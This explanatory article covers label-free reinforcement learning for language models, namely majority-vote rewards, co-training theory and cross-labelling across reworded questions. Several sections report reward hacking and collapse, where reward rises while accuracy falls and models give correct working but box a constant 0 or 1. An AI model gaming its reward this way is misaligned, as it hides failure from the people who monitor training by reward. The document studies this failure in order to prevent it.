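# Training language models on agreement between paraphrases, teacher copies and separate models

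## How a model is trained on its own majority answer, and how that fails

Label-free reinforcement learning methods improve a language model on questions that have no answer key. The model attempts each question many times, some procedure turns the attempts into a provisional answer, and training makes the attempts that reached this answer more likely. The simplest procedure is a majority vote among the attempts. Voting works surprisingly well for a while, but long runs tend to produce a model whose attempts agree on wrong answers. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several remedies that take the provisional answer from another source.

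### Training with an answer key

The ordinary version of this training needs an answer key. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a question, and in reinforcement learning the model being trained is called the *policy*. Sampling from the policy once produces a *rollout*, which is one complete response with reasoning and a final answer. The model is prompted to put the final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box, so that a short program can find it. The program ignores the reasoning and gives a *gold reward* of 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

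One case study in *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a problem in which the model must write 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) as an irreducible fraction m/n and then find m + n. The innermost sum is 10/3, the next is 33/10, and the whole expression is 109/33, so the answer is 142.

Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts and three of them box 142. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scores each rollout against the average of its own group:

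$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an *advantage* of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, GRPO clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to a narrow band around 1, and adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model.

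When all eight rollouts get the same reward, the formula gives each an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from that question. The formula also gives successes a larger advantage when they are rarer. A single success among eight rollouts gets +2.65, while each of seven successes gets only +0.38.

### Replacing the key with a vote

Answer keys cost money, and for some questions nobody has one. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expect labelling by hand to become impractical as tasks grow in number and complexity. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) consider future models that would have to train on problems people cannot grade because they do not know the correct solution. Both groups rely on the older observation that if a model answers a question many times, its most common answer is right more often than a single answer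 is.

That most common answer can replace the answer key. The policy produces its rollouts, and the program extracts the boxed answers and counts them. The most frequent one becomes the *pseudo-label*, a model-produced answer that training treats as correct. Under the *majority-vote reward*, each rollout that matches the pseudo-label earns 1 and every other rollout earns 0. Despite the name, the winning answer needs only more votes than any other answer, even if that is less than half. The later steps, including GRPO, don't change.

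If the five wrong rollouts in the example all box different numbers, 142 wins the vote with three rollouts, and every reward is the same as it would be with the answer key. The rewards go wrong when a wrong answer gets the most votes. Suppose three rollouts stop early and box the numerator, 109, two box 142, and the other three each box a different number.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage with gold reward | Advantage with majority-vote reward |
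|---|---|---|---|
| 142 (correct) | 2 | +1.73 | −0.77 |
| 109 | 3 | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Three other numbers | 1 each | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The policy now learns to stop at the numerator, and the two rollouts that did the sum correctly count as mistakes.

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), Zuo and colleagues trained models on the benchmark questions themselves, without their answers. For each question, the majority answer among 64 rollouts serves as the label, and 32 of those rollouts are used to train the policy. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on the 500 problems of MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

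Training can raise a model's accuracy above that of its initial vote, even though it learns only from its own votes. On AMC, another competition set, single answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up more than 20 points more accurate than its initial vote. Each step takes a new vote, so the pseudo-labels improved along with the model. On MATH-500, the label-free run came close to the accuracy of a run that trained on the true test answers.

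Some of the reported gains may not come from the majority vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled, citing experiments in which models improved under spurious rewards or because test questions had leaked into their earlier training. The gains in TTRL also shrink as questions get harder. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on each level separately, it gained 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. They attribute the smaller gains to the model's lack of prior knowledge about harder questions.

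A majority vote that is usually wrong can still train a model, because most of the rewards it produces can be correct. On AIME 2024, only 37 percent of the initial pseudo-labels were correct, but 92 percent of the individual rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A wrong rollout should get a reward of 0, and a wrong pseudo-label also gives it 0 as long as the two answers differ. They often did, because the untrained model's errors varied widely and its most frequent answer made up just 16.6 percent of its output. A correct pseudo-label gives every rollout the correct reward, so the 8 percent of rewards that were wrong must all have fallen on the 63 percent of questions with a wrong label, where they affected about one rollout in eight.

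That count makes the vote look more reliable than it is, because GRPO does not weight all rewards equally. When one rollout in six gives the popular wrong answer, each of those rollouts gets an advantage of +2.24, while each rollout that correctly receives a reward of 0 gets −0.45. The protection also depends on the rollouts' answers being spread out, and training on a vote removes that spread.

### From early gains to collapse

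Shafayat and colleagues used the same reward on larger training sets and tested the model on competition problems that were not in those sets. They also started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 16 questions per step and 32 rollouts per question. Rollouts without an extractable answer did not count in the vote, and a question was dropped from the batch if none of its rollouts had an extractable answer. Instead of GRPO they used RLOO, which subtracts from each rollout's reward the mean reward of the other rollouts for the same question and does not divide by the standard deviation. If three of eight rollouts earned the reward, those three would each get +0.71 and the other five would each get −0.43.

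At first, training without an answer key raises accuracy about as much as training with one (gold rewards). With 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, or with 919 past AIME problems, the label-free run reached about the same peak as the gold-reward run and roughly doubled the base model's accuracy. On the harder DAPO collection, with 17,398 problems, accuracy rose alongside the gold-reward run, peaked after some 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of what gold rewards eventually achieved, and then fell. One pass over DAPO takes nearly 1,100 steps at 16 questions a step, so the decline began around the middle of the first pass. Accuracy also fell on MATH, but only after more than two passes. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also stayed stable on MATH and broke down on DAPO.

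In the failing run, the majority-vote reward jumps just as accuracy on the test problems falls, so the run looks successful if judged by reward alone. The KL divergence from the base model rises sharply at the same time. This stage, in which reward stays high or rises while accuracy drops sharply, is usually called *collapse*. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with a few incoherent tokens and a boxed 1.

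Someone training without an answer key would have no accuracy curve, only a reward near its maximum and any warning from the divergence. Shafayat and colleagues could find the peak in accuracy with a validation set of about 170 problems, 1 percent of DAPO, but those problems need gold answers. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also prevented collapse for the length of their runs, which fits their guess that harder data causes it sooner.

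*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. In the idealised update that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give in *No Free Lunch*, each step multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by a constant. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40 percent, the correct one at 30, and the rest is scattered among other answers. If the constant is 1.65 and the vote always finds the most likely answer, the wrong answer rises to 52 percent after one step, 75 after three and 99 after ten, while the correct one falls to 24 after one step and 13 after three. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) call such a wrong answer "false-popular", and they found that wrong majorities become much more common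 as questions get harder.

If questions didn't affect one another, a loop of this kind would only lock in the model's initial most common answer to each. A model can end up answering 1 to everything because the same weights produce all its answers, so training on one question affects the others. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a policy that gives the same response to every prompt earns the maximum reward. They conjecture that a steady supply of new questions pushes the policy towards this shortcut, especially where it is easier to learn than the mathematics. This pressure fades on a small set of questions. When they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model came to give a consistent answer to nearly every problem, the learning signal faded, and accuracy held.

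*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) supports this with direct interventions. Earlier theory had treated each problem in isolation, but these experiments traced collapse to a direction of change that the training problems share. Removing that direction prevented collapse entirely, and adding it back caused collapse again. Collapse also grew with the size of the training set, which would explain why TTRL, with its small benchmarks, reported training curves without collapse.

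### A correct solution with 0 in the box

The continued fraction from the beginning shows the shortcut within a response. After majority-vote training, the model in Zhang and colleagues' *Co-rewarding* simplifies the innermost fraction to 10/3, proceeds to 33/10 and 109/33, and adds 109 and 33 to get 142. In the next line it gives the value of m + n as 0 and boxes the 0. Their measurements of pseudo-label accuracy are consistent with this example. Under majority voting, accuracy improves briefly and then falls to almost zero.

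*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two more examples, from a different model and subject. At step 846 of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose and that a wheel slowed by friction reaches a top speed of τ₀/k. Yet both responses end in a boxed 0, and they receive a majority-vote reward of 1.0 because all the other rollouts also end in a boxed 0.

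In all three cases the model can still solve the problem. The reward depends only on the boxed answer, so the policy can keep reasoning as before while giving a final answer that no longer follows from the reasoning. Anyone who read the working would notice the mismatch at once, but it can't be detected by counting final answers. In Shafayat and colleagues' model, the reasoning was also gone by step 1,200. Perhaps longer training would have had the same effect in these three cases, but the models are different and nobody has tracked one of them from the first state to the second.

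Other label-free rewards use the policy's confidence instead of a vote, and they fail differently. *Self-certainty* measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response. Entropy rewards favor predictions concentrated on few tokens. Zhang and colleagues show in *No Free Lunch* that all these rewards lower the policy's entropy, and in their experiments most base models improved for about 20 steps and then declined. Much of the early gain came from better formatting. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, the number of badly formatted responses fell from 67 to 3 in those 20 steps, while the number of correct answers, regardless of format, went from 291 to 289. By step 40, the number of correct answers had fallen to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but its own breakdown lists that as the number of wrong answers.) The model used fewer words such as "but" and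 "wait", which mark a change of course in the reasoning, and it jumped to conclusions.

With more training, confidence rewards can make a model repeat itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares five label-free rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Both entropy rewards led to repetition, since average entropy falls when the model writes tokens it already predicts with near certainty. A reward for the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each additional token lowers that probability. In *Co-rewarding*, the model trained on entropy gets to 109/33 on the continued fraction, then keeps adding layers to the fraction until it hits the length limit. The model trained on self-certainty never starts the calculation and fills its response with repetitive sentences about understanding mathematics.

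In the five-way comparison, majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass over DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues, also using DAPO, saw the decline begin half a pass in, so the timing evidently depends on the model and the settings. Tuning the settings in the five-way comparison delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

Each of these rewards depends only on the responses it grades, so anything that makes the responses more alike or more confident raises the reward. The remedies take the label from somewhere other than the responses being rewarded. Even a modest separation seems to help. Shafayat and colleagues made their training more stable by collecting the votes once, from the model before training, and keeping those labels fixed.

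Researchers have tried four main sources for the label: a reworded version of the question, a *teacher copy* (a frozen or slowly updated copy of the policy), another model or a differently prompted copy of the same one, and a program that computes the answer. Each source gives a second *view*, a separate route to an answer. *Cross-labelling* means rewarding answers from one view for matching the pseudo-label from another. For example, a rollout that boxes 0 is rewarded only if the pseudo-label from the other view is also 0.

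## What a second view must supply: the theory of co-training

Cross-labelling descends from *co-training*, a method that uses many unlabelled examples to supplement a few labelled ones. It trains two classifiers that see different information about the same example, and each supplies labels for the other. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) proved that this works under certain conditions, which later papers weakened. The proofs show what a second view has to contribute, but they concern classifiers that choose from a fixed set of labels, so they don't apply directly to a policy that writes out solutions.

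### Page text and link text

Blum and Mitchell wanted to pick out course home pages among 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments. One view of a page was the words on it, and the other was the words in the links that pointed to it from elsewhere. About 22 percent of the pages were course pages, and the algorithm started with the correct labels for only 12 pages, 3 of them course pages. It also had a pool of 75 unlabelled pages, and it repeated these steps 30 times:

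1. Train one simple word-counting classifier on the page text of the labelled pages and another on their link text.
2. Let each classifier pick from the pool the one page it is most confident is a course page and the three it is most confident are not.
3. Add these pages to the labelled set, with the labels the classifiers gave them.
4. Refill the pool with eight new pages.

The algorithm thus adds as many as 240 labels to the original 12. On held-out pages, the page-text classifier had an error rate of 12.9 percent when trained on the 12 labelled pages alone and 6.2 percent after co-training. The error rate of the two classifiers combined fell from 11.1 to 5.0 percent. The link-text classifier barely improved, from 12.4 to 11.6 percent, perhaps because links contain so few words, but its labels still helped the page-text classifier. A link can make it obvious that a page belongs to a course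 when the page's own text is hard to classify, so the page-text classifier gets a label it could not have produced itself.

### Learning from a poor set of labels

Blum and Mitchell's theorem assumes that each view is *sufficient*, meaning that some rule can label every page correctly from the page text alone, and another can do so from the links alone. It also assumes that the views are *conditionally independent* given the label, so that among course pages, the words on a page carry no information about the words in the links to it, and likewise among other pages. One view also needs a weak starting classifier, which flags a reasonable share of pages and does somewhat better than chance on them. Under these assumptions, unlabelled pages are enough to train an accurate classifier if the learner for the other view can cope with randomly wrong labels.

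Suppose the starting classifier flags every page that contains the word "handouts", that 10 percent of pages contain it, and that half of those are course pages. It then flags 5 of every 22 course pages (22.7 percent) and 5 of every 78 other pages (6.4 percent). It is a poor classifier, missing more than three quarters of the course pages, but its labels are good enough for training a second classifier on the link text. Because of independence, the course pages it flags are a random sample with respect to their link text. A course page has a 22.7 percent chance of a positive label whatever the links to it say, against 6.4 percent for any other page. With enough pages, a learner can tell the two rates apart. The proof shows that any weakly useful starting classifier produces such a gap.

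Now suppose that "handouts" also appears on conference pages, and that links to those pages contain the word "conference". The wrong labels then follow a pattern in the link text, so the link classifier learns that "conference" indicates a course. More data of the same kind will only increase its confidence in this error.

The independence assumption is so strong that the unlabelled pages almost determine the labels by themselves. Two pages with the same text must have the same label, and so must two pages with the same link text. If any course-page text can occur with any course-page link, these constraints give all the course pages one label, and the same reasoning applies to the other pages. Only four labellings satisfy every constraint: the correct one, its reverse, all positive and all negative. The starting classifier is needed only to choose among them. Blum and Mitchell concede that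 a result this strong makes the assumption look less plausible. In the all-positive and all-negative labellings, the views agree perfectly but the labels are worthless, as are the answers of a policy that boxes 1 after every question.

### How disagreement bounds error

Without labels, nobody can measure how often either view is wrong, but anyone can count how often the two disagree. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2002), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved that under conditional independence a low disagreement rate implies a low error rate. The idea is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions. Let the views have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the same for both answers. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

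$$D = e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1) = e_1 + e_2(1-2e_1)$$

If $e_1$ is below one half, the last term cannot be negative, so $e_1$ is at most $D$. The same holds for $e_2$. If two such views disagree on 5 percent of questions, neither can be wrong on more than 5 percent.

The error rates must be restricted to below one half because two views that are always wrong also agree all the time, and unlabelled data cannot distinguish them from two that are always right. The full theorem therefore bounds the error only up to a relabelling of the classes, and a few labelled examples are needed to determine which class is which.

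The full theorem covers any number of labels, and classifiers that sometimes give no answer. For each label $i$, take the examples to which the second view assigns $i$ and on which the first view also gives an answer. Let $d_i$ be the share of these on which the first view disagrees. Sampling error aside, if $d_i$ is below one half for every label, then each label stands for a different true class, and the first view's error on that class is at most

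$$\frac{d_i}{1-2d_i}$$

At 10 percent disagreement the bound is 12.5 percent, and at one third it reaches 100 percent and is useless. Dasgupta and colleagues explain the result by arguing that if the label is the only thing connecting page text to link text, rules based on each can agree more often than chance only if both rules carry information about the label.

Two constant views do not satisfy the theorem's condition, because every label has to occur often enough to estimate $d_i$. For mathematics problems with an unlimited range of answers, nobody could check this condition label by label. The sampling error is also small only when the number of examples is large relative to the number of bits needed to describe both classifiers. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 112 billion bits to write out at 16 bits per weight, and the DAPO collection has 17,398 problems, so the bound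 gives no usable number for a language model. The reasoning behind the bound may still apply, but only to the extent that the views' errors are independent.

### Weaker conditions than independence

Real data typically violate conditional independence, and Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a milder condition called *weak dependence*. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, state it as follows. Among the positive examples, let $S_1$ be any set of page texts and $S_2$ any set of link texts. Independence requires that $\Pr(S_2 \mid S_1) = \Pr(S_2)$. Weak dependence requires only that

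$$\Pr(S_2 \mid S_1) \ge \alpha \Pr(S_2)$$

for some $\alpha$ above zero. Some combinations of page and link text can be rarer than independence predicts, but only by a limited factor.

This is enough to get from a small set of confident labels to nearly all of the positives in one round. Suppose the page-text classifier is confident about a few course pages, and the link-text classifier trains on those until it misses at most 1 percent of them. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, it misses at most 10 percent of all course pages, because if it missed more, the kinds of link it misses would make up more than 1 percent of the small set. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) formalises weak dependence as an upper limit instead, so that no combination occurs more than $\tau$ times as often as it would under independence. This also limits how often both views make a mistake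 on the same page. If each view misses 20 percent of the course pages, both would miss 4 percent under independence and at most 12 percent with $\tau$ = 3.

Balcan and colleagues showed that an even weaker condition is sufficient if the views keep teaching each other over many rounds. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ now be the sets on which each view is confident. The positive examples are $\varepsilon$-*expanding* if, for all such sets,

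$$\Pr(\text{exactly one confident}) \ge \varepsilon \cdot \min\left[\Pr(\text{both confident}), \Pr(\text{neither confident})\right]$$

Each view can learn from the examples about which only the other is confident. The condition guarantees a supply of these examples until the confident region covers nearly everything. In each round, both views train on every example about which at least one is confident. The region where both are confident grows by a factor of at least $1 + \varepsilon/2$ per round (25 percent growth for $\varepsilon = 0.5$) as long as it is smaller than the region where neither is confident. After that, the part outside it halves at least once every $8/\varepsilon$ rounds.

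For example, suppose the positive pages fall into many clusters by text and many clusters by links, and each text cluster occurs with only three link clusters. Most combinations never occur, so even the assumption of weak dependence fails. A label can still spread from one text cluster to three link clusters, from those to other text clusters, and eventually to all the positive pages, provided no part of the network of clusters is nearly isolated.

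In return for such a weak condition on the data, the theorem makes a strong assumption about the classifiers: they can abstain, but they are never confident and wrong. Balcan and colleagues also worked out roughly what happens when this fails because the views contradict each other on a small fraction of examples. Let $c$ be the share of positives that the confident region covers and $o$ the share of negatives that it covers by mistake. Both grow slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 1, at rates proportional to $c(1-c)$ and $o(1-o)$. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, accuracy improves as long as the first rate is higher. The difference between them is

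$$c(1-c) - o(1-o) = (c-o)(1-c-o)$$

As long as $c$ is larger than $o$, this turns negative once $c + o$ exceeds 1. So if the labels have reached 90 percent of the positives when they reach 10 percent of the negatives, accuracy peaks at 90 percent and then falls. In simulations with 5,000 clusters per class on each side and noise rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, accuracy rose and then fell much as predicted. The accuracy curve of a label-free run that collapses has the same shape. The comparison is limited, because a policy doesn't spread labels through a fixed network, but the simulations show that a second view can help for many rounds and still end up spreading errors.

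*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) extends this kind of argument to strong models that train on a weaker model's labels, with Blum and Mitchell's result as a special case. It replaces the two views with a *neighbourhood* around each example, such as the set of its fluent paraphrases. Expansion now means that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose one wording of a question has the wrong label and three paraphrases have the right one. If the student model gives all four wordings the same answer, matching the wrong label means missing the three right ones. The student therefore fits the training labels better by contradicting the teacher on the first wording, and it can end up more accurate than the labels it trained on.

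A student trained on imperfect labels may repeat their mistakes or improve on them, depending on the student. In Lang and colleagues' example, the labels for a sentiment classifier come from a rule that calls a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only weighs individual words can put all its weight on those two and reproduce the rule, mistakes included. A classifier built on a pretrained model's sentence representations does better than the rule. If the labels are wrong for all the paraphrases of a question, training for consistency across them only reinforces the mistake.

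### The arithmetic of agreement

If two views are each wrong on 20 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so the views agree on 68 percent of the questions. When they agree, they are right 0.64/0.68 = 94.1 percent of the time.

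*Error correlation* measures how much more often the views are wrong together than they would be if their errors were independent. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the views are wrong on exactly the same questions. In this example, both views are wrong on 4 percent of the questions at a correlation of 0 and on 20 percent at a correlation of 1. At 0.5, both are wrong on 12 percent and both are right on 72 percent. The views now agree more often, on 84 percent of the questions, but when they agree they are right 85.7 percent of the time, less often than with independent errors. At a correlation of 1, they always agree and are right 80 percent of the time, no more often than one view alone. So if agreement rises during training, the views may be getting better or merely more alike.

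Two views' errors can be correlated even when the views share no misconception. Suppose both views always answer the easy half of the questions correctly, and on the other half each is wrong 40 percent of the time, independently of the other. Each view is then wrong on 20 percent of all questions. If their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on 4 percent of questions, but here both are wrong on 8 percent. The correlation between their errors is 0.25, and agreed answers are right 89.5 percent of the time. Independence given the label requires that the views' results have nothing in common except the correct answer, so differences in difficulty are enough to violate it.

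Open-ended questions are more favourable, because two wrong views usually give different answers. With ten equally likely wrong answers, two independent wrong views agree only one time in ten. The table assumes independent errors throughout.

| Error rate of each view | Possible wrong answers | How often the views agree | How often the agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | One (yes-or-no question) | 68.0% | 94.1% |
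| 20% | Ten, equally likely | 64.4% | 99.4% |
| 60% | One (yes-or-no question) | 52.0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | Ten, equally likely | 19.6% | 81.6% |
| 60% | One popular answer makes up half of the errors, the rest are scattered | 25.0% | 64.0% |

When two views are usually wrong, their agreement on a yes-or-no question is a sign that the answer is wrong. On an open-ended question, it can still be good evidence that the answer is right, because wrong answers scatter. The "lucky hit" in majority voting depends on the same scatter. The last row shows how a popular wrong answer weakens the evidence. In the continued fraction from the previous section, a solver who stops early gets 109 however the problem is worded, so a second wording offers little protection against that mistake.

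Under cross-labelling, if each view answered a yes-or-no question once and was wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the other, 94.1 percent of the rewarded answers would be right. Half of the unrewarded answers would also be right, because when the views disagree, each is equally likely to be right. As with majority voting, such averages can overstate how reliable the rewards are, because of how GRPO weights the rewards.

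### Co-teaching and mislabelled data

Human labels contain mistakes too, and a neural network that trains on them for long enough will memorise the mistakes. Co-teaching, which Bo Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two networks to filter them out. The networks start from different random weights and train on the same data. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its loss is smallest, meaning those where its predictions best fit the given labels, and the other network trains only on those. Networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions, so early in training a small loss suggests that the label is correct. The networks discard no examples at first, then a growing share that rises towards an estimate of the share of wrong labels.

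The exchange is meant to keep a network from reinforcing its own mistakes. If a network selected its own training examples, it would keep selecting any mislabeled example it had already fitted, because the loss on that example would be small. The other network may not have fitted the same wrong label, in which case it can leave the example out.

In Co-teaching, both networks see the whole example, whereas co-training divides the information between them. The Co-teaching networks differ only in their starting weights and in what they have learned since. Most second views for language models are like this, and Zhang and colleagues, including Han, cite Co-teaching as one inspiration for the teacher copy in *Co-rewarding*. But Co-teaching uses fixed labels from outside, and the networks only select which ones to train on. In label-free reinforcement learning the models also produce the labels,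 so no outside label contradicts them if they both drift towards the same wrong answer.

### What does not carry over to reinforcement learning

In the web-page example, independence is a property of the data. The page-text classifier has no access to the links, and training cannot change that. Dasgupta and colleagues' bound holds even for classifiers chosen because they agree. But two wordings of a mathematics problem both contain the whole problem. If a policy makes different mistakes on them, it does so because of how it happens to react to the wording, and training can remove that difference. Each update changes the answers, and the reward favours agreement between the two views whether or not the answers are right. A low disagreement rate at the end of such training is therefore much weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be for the web pages.

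Rewordings also fail to connect one question with another. Any course-page text can in principle occur with many different links, and chains of such pairs carry labels from page to page, but a reworded question is paired only with its original. If both views are confident about the same half of the questions and no others, there is no example on which exactly one view is confident, and expansion fails completely. Balcan and colleagues partly allow for this, since the condition only has to hold for confident sets that the classifiers can represent, and a model that generalises across questions cannot be confident about arbitrary subsets. With a policy, then, the weights have to connect the questions, and they can spread either a correct method or a boxed 0 from one question to the next.

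With reworded questions and teacher copies, the two views also come from the same weights or from weights with a common origin. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that when the current policy answers both wordings, the labels remain "partially entangled with the policy". Any update that changes the policy's answers to one wording can also change its answers to the other. A teacher copy has its own weights, but these are earlier versions or averages of the policy's weights.

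Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, use models that share no parameters and explicitly build on co-training. They argue that separate weights are not enough, because two models that behave almost identically will reinforce the same wrong answers. Their theory considers one question at a time and treats all wrong answers as one. It assumes that the two models' sets of rollouts are independent given the current policies. This is a much weaker assumption than Blum and Mitchell's, which applies across the whole collection of questions and so rules out models that tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose two models have learned the same misconception, and each gives the same wrong answer to a question 90 percent of the time. Their rollouts are still independent draws, so the assumption in *Co-RL* holds, yet both majority votes will almost always be wrong. The theory can therefore describe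 how two models influence each other on a question, but it can't predict how often they will share a mistake.

Du, Ling and Zhou point out in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?* that even with ordinary data, users often don't know whether two given views are sufficient and independent. Lang and colleagues prove that their expansion condition can be checked on a finite sample. But the check involves comparing correctly and incorrectly labelled examples, so it requires some true labels, which a label-free method is supposed to do without.

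Co-training also labels selectively. Blum and Mitchell's classifiers each chose four pages to label from a pool of 75 and left the rest for later. A plain majority vote labels every question, even when the winning answer has few votes. On hard questions, most of these labels can be wrong, so majority voting is far from meeting the assumption that a view is never confident and wrong.

A reward also teaches less than a label. When the link-text classifier labels a page, the page-text classifier trains on that label directly, even if it had given the label a low probability. Under cross-labelling, the policy does not train on the other view's answer directly and is only rewarded for rollouts that match it. If none match, GRPO learns nothing from the question. A policy that finds the correct answer 5 percent of the time has a 34 percent chance of producing it at least once in eight rollouts.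 So a correct label has no effect on most such questions, even though these are the ones where the policy has the most to learn from another view.

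## Rewarding agreement across reworded questions

Rewording the question takes the least compute of the ways to get a second set of answers for comparison, because it needs no second model. The policy answers both versions, and the two sets of answers will disagree where its mistakes depend on the wording.

### Exchanging majority answers

Zhang and colleagues call their version of this idea Co-rewarding-I (Co-rewarding-II and III use a teacher copy). Before training, Qwen3-32B, which is larger than any of the policies, rewrites every question. Its instructions are to use new wording and a new real-world setting but keep the same mathematics and answer. In one example, the equation 1/2 + 1/x = 5/6 becomes a story about two pipes that together fill five sixths of a tank in an hour. One pipe fills half the tank in that time, the other fills 1/x of it, and x is 3 in both versions.

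Training then repeats these steps:

1. The policy produces eight rollouts on the original question and eight on the rewording.
2. A program finds the most frequent answer in each group.
3. Rollouts on the original earn 1 for matching the majority answer to the rewording, and rollouts on the rewording earn 1 for matching the majority answer to the original.
4. GRPO computes the advantages separately within each group of eight, and the policy trains on both groups.

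When the two groups have the same majority answer, every rollout gets the same reward it would have got from its own group's vote. Cross-labelling therefore changes training only on questions where the majority answers differ, and at most one of those answers can be right.

Suppose a model is given the continued fraction problem whose answer is 142. On the original wording, three rollouts stop early and give 109, two give 142, and three give other numbers. On the rewording, four give 142, two give 109, and two give other numbers.

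| Rollouts | Advantage with own majority as label | Advantage with cross-labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, 142 (two rollouts) | −0.77 | +1.73 |
| Original wording, 109 (three rollouts) | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Rewording, 142 (four rollouts) | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Rewording, 109 (two rollouts) | −1.00 | +1.73 |

Cross-labelling has moved the correct label to the original wording, where 142 was losing, and the wrong label to the rewording, where 142 was winning, without adding any correct labels. Voting within one wording widens the leading answer's margin, while cross-labelling narrows it as long as the wordings disagree. This slows the policy's drift towards the answer it already gives most often, but doesn't determine which answer eventually wins under both wordings.

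The exchange favours the correct answer if wrong answers are specific to one wording. If none of the reworded rollouts had boxed 109, none of them would have earned a reward, and the model would have learned nothing from them under GRPO. It would still have learned to answer 142 to the original wording. So the method depends on correct answers appearing under both wordings more often than any particular mistake does.

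### Results on MATH

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with majority voting and then with Co-rewarding-I. GSM8K is a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems.

| Policy | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 79.8 → 81.2 | 89.8 → 93.7 | 49.1 → 51.2 | 15.8 → 15.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 77.4 → 78.8 | 90.1 → 91.3 | 45.3 → 46.1 | 10.1 → 13.9 |
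| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 65.2 → 67.6 | 81.6 → 83.0 | 34.8 → 32.2 | 7.5 → 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4 → 74.6 | 84.5 → 89.6 | 41.0 → 41.3 | 11.0 → 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.6 → 65.4 | 82.4 → 84.5 | 33.1 → 30.6 | 5.1 → 5.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.8 → 50.2 | 78.8 → 79.5 | 20.5 → 23.8 | 9.3 → 10.0 |

All six models do better on MATH-500 and GSM8K, by an average of 1.6 and 2.4 points. On the two smaller competition sets, four of the six do better.

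Scores like these don't always show how differently the runs end. For Qwen3-4B-Base trained on a harder collection, Zhang and colleagues report majority-voting results from before and after collapse. Their main comparison uses the earlier score, 73.4 percent on MATH-500. After collapse, the same run scores 2.8 percent. On a benchmark that doesn't use boxed answers, the collapsed model still predicts the output of short programs almost as well as before (52.8 percent against 53.0). This is consistent with the earlier examples of correct reasoning that ends in a boxed 0.

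Rewording also doubles the number of questions and rollouts, so the comparison with majority voting doesn't isolate the effect of cross-labelling. To isolate it, Zhang and colleagues also trained on both wordings using each wording's own majority answer as its label. Cross-labelling beat this on six of eight benchmarks with Qwen3-8B-Base and on five of eight with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Training | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 |
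|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording only | 79.8 | 89.8 | 46.8 |
| Rewording only | 79.2 | 91.5 | 44.0 |
| Both, each with its own majority | 80.2 | 93.5 | 48.0 |
| Both, with cross-labelling | 81.2 | 93.7 | 50.2 |

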